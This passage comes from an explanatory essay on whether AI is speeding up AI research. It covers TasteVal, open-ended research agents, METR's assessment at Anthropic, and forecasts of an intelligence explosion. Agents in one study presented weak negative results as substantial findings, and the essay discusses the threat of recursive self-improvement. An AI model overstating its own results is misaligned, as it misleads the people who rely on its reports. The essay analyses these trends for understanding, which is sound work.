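Telling an explosion from a fizzle might be difficult even after full automation. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 10.7 months with r at 1.2 and 14.3 months with r at 0.8. But Cunningham and colleagues list two widely different estimates of algorithmic progress across all of AI development, not just the main training run. One is 3.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months, and the other is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Current measurements are too rough to show the early difference, though it would become obvious after several more doublings.

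None of this makes evidence useless. The workshop participants still wanted more of it, and Toner and colleagues marked six indicators as especially valuable. Three concern what AI can do in general:

- completing tasks that take people a long time, ideally several months
- handling "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or involve other people
- picking up new facts, skills and ideas while working, as people do

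The other three come from inside AI companies. One is the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff give AI, including how often people step in and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Another is the measured pace of AI R&D, such as how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The last is the researchers' own impressions, which the authors value while acknowledging that these sometimes mislead.

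No benchmark designed specifically for AI R&D made the list of most valuable indicators. Toner and colleagues arrange such tests as a ladder, from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, where AI would have to succeed for R&D to be fully automated. They suggest watching how quickly AI improves on the lower rungs, but that helps only if the upper rungs are the same kind of problem, which the two sides dispute.

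Two indicators without the top mark may deserve more attention. One is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, which would be the clearest sign of an expanding pie. The other is how companies divide their R&D spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues need those shares to estimate the returns to research, but they found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research.

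## Tests and company data since the essay

Toner expected research taste to hold AI back even after coding tools stopped making so many mistakes. Most tests of AI research reveal little about taste, because they score finished work, which also depends on coding skill. Two studies from the second half of 2026 come closer to measuring it. In the same months, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

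### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results but cannot run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports back. Human experts used the same Coder, so differences in results should mostly come from how well the models and the experts chose experiments and interpreted the outcomes.

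The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a common AI chip, and ran one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

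They measure taste as compute efficiency. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven tasks it did not refuse. That figure averages six runs per task, while the human baseline is the best of at least two attempts, so the comparison, if anything, favours the humans. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123.

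The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress usually slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small gains, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. A fast-rising multiplier means models save more and more compute, but their results may be improving much more slowly.

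The tasks are also tidier than most AI research, with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

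One result bears on whether AI labour can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, and it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient. The uncertainty interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be zero, but the efficiency multiplier rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings they tried. If that holds at larger scales, a company could get more out of the same experiments by spending more on reasoning about them.

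### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Models seem to be weaker at coming up with new ideas. In early experiments by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents struggled to generate them, possibly because they focused too much on code changes others had already submitted. The company then ran newer models without internet access. These models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones.

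In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Toner, tested agents on whole research questions. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

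The agents started well, proposing research directions close to the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts through dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

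Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the model or software probably does not explain them. Some failures, such as losing track of time and ignoring length limits, look fixable. The failure to recognise when evidence is insufficient to answer a question is much closer to what Toner meant by a lack of taste.

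These results are compatible with TasteVal. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, has a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, close to the best experts, but the two tests set different tasks. TasteVal fixes the problem and provides a score, so a model can do well by trying good known techniques early and dropping bad ones quickly. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 reaches the expert's result with less compute, which doesn't require an idea the expert lacked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to aim for and had to decide what would count as an answer.

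Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for invention directly. They had a model sort 540 submissions into tuned versions of known recipes, new combinations of known parts, known parts with structural changes, and methods with at least one wholly new part. None had a wholly new part, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent were tuned recipes, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent had structural changes. People doing ordinary research for a few days on one chip don't invent much, so the lack of invention in TasteVal doesn't distinguish the models from them.

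How much this matters for the feedback loop depends on how much of AI progress needs new methods. If Favaro and Clark are right that most of it comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, models could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their trend may slow if further gains require new ideas. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is hard to test because experts disagree. Anthropic built a test of that kind of judgment from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77 percent of the time.

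### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Tests like these can show what a model does on a chosen task, but not how much it speeds up a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on work done inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October by a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. According to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment used about fifteen interviews with employees, along with internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

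METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

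When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. METR also notes that models are close to the top score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

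METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People were therefore still running the research, and the acceleration is evidence of a large productivity gain but not of the full automation that Toner's condition requires.

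METR also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months. According to Globaia, METR's view of those bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven-week assessment, and METR acknowledges that it may be missing some. Those changes make its forecast a weak guide to the next 12 months.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models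 more capable.

METR and Anthropic drew somewhat different conclusions from the evidence available to both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

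### A jump or a faster pace

Including the unreleased models in METR's data raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models also weaken the argument that Anthropic's progress took one big step when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

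A jump could still explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. There are few points to fit, and dprkay had to guess which family one of the unreleased models belonged to. On this reading, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate, and projecting the whole rise forward would count the jump as part of the trend.

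METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters because a jump caused by a much larger training run would be weak evidence that AI is improving AI.

### If the acceleration compounds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, whose interviews Toner cited in 2025, works backwards from the doubled pace in METR's estimate and takes it as a sign that AI now helps researchers far more than a doubling suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

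The growth in AI capabilities comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before and total progress doubles, progress in algorithms must have more than doubled. When algorithms supplied a share a of the earlier progress, they must now improve 1 + 1/a times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. If AI speeds up only the researchers, their work must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms:

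| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Speed-up needed in algorithmic progress | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Four fifths | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |

Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times for algorithms matches the first two rows. If algorithms supplied a larger share, the bottom row is closer. To allow for doubt about METR's figures, Cotra widens the range for researchers' work to 4 to 9 times, then raises it to around 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is like letting each researcher do ten days of work each day, which would help much more than giving each one nine colleagues.

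Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would reduce 12 to 8. Kwa's simplest estimate, 2.8 times, is much lower, though it is based on older data and covers only coding.

Cotra's more alarming conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up the researchers, who would produce the next models sooner. This conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. As ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows only at its old rate, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its former pace. A steady doubled pace would therefore suggest that AI's help is growing, but progress would accelerate further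 only if that help grew faster still. METR's central estimate compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it cannot show whether the pace is still rising.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, found the estimate surprising enough to change its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. All of the forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones, unless companies deliberately slow down. An observation so unlikely under their model is a good reason to doubt the model as well as to move the forecast earlier. The forecasters did look for what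 had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the papers on r, the returns to software research, drew a more cautious conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

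- More capable models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because labour grew quickly while the index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress.
- More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments gets in the way. This is where Davidson has learned least.
- More research effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than before, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

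Whitfill and Wu's two models disagree about the middle stage. In the first version of his post, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that a doubling without a compute bottleneck "rules out" strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. Six days later he had changed this to "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view", on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The weaker wording is safer because METR's finding concerns training compute. If Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than before, chips account for some of the doubling.

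Neither version rules out a later limit. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace, and one company's doubling is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has trained at yet, in which case research would have to wait for larger training runs, however good the AI researchers became. Davidson concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable", but expects automated research to make progress much faster, even if the pace doesn't keep accelerating.
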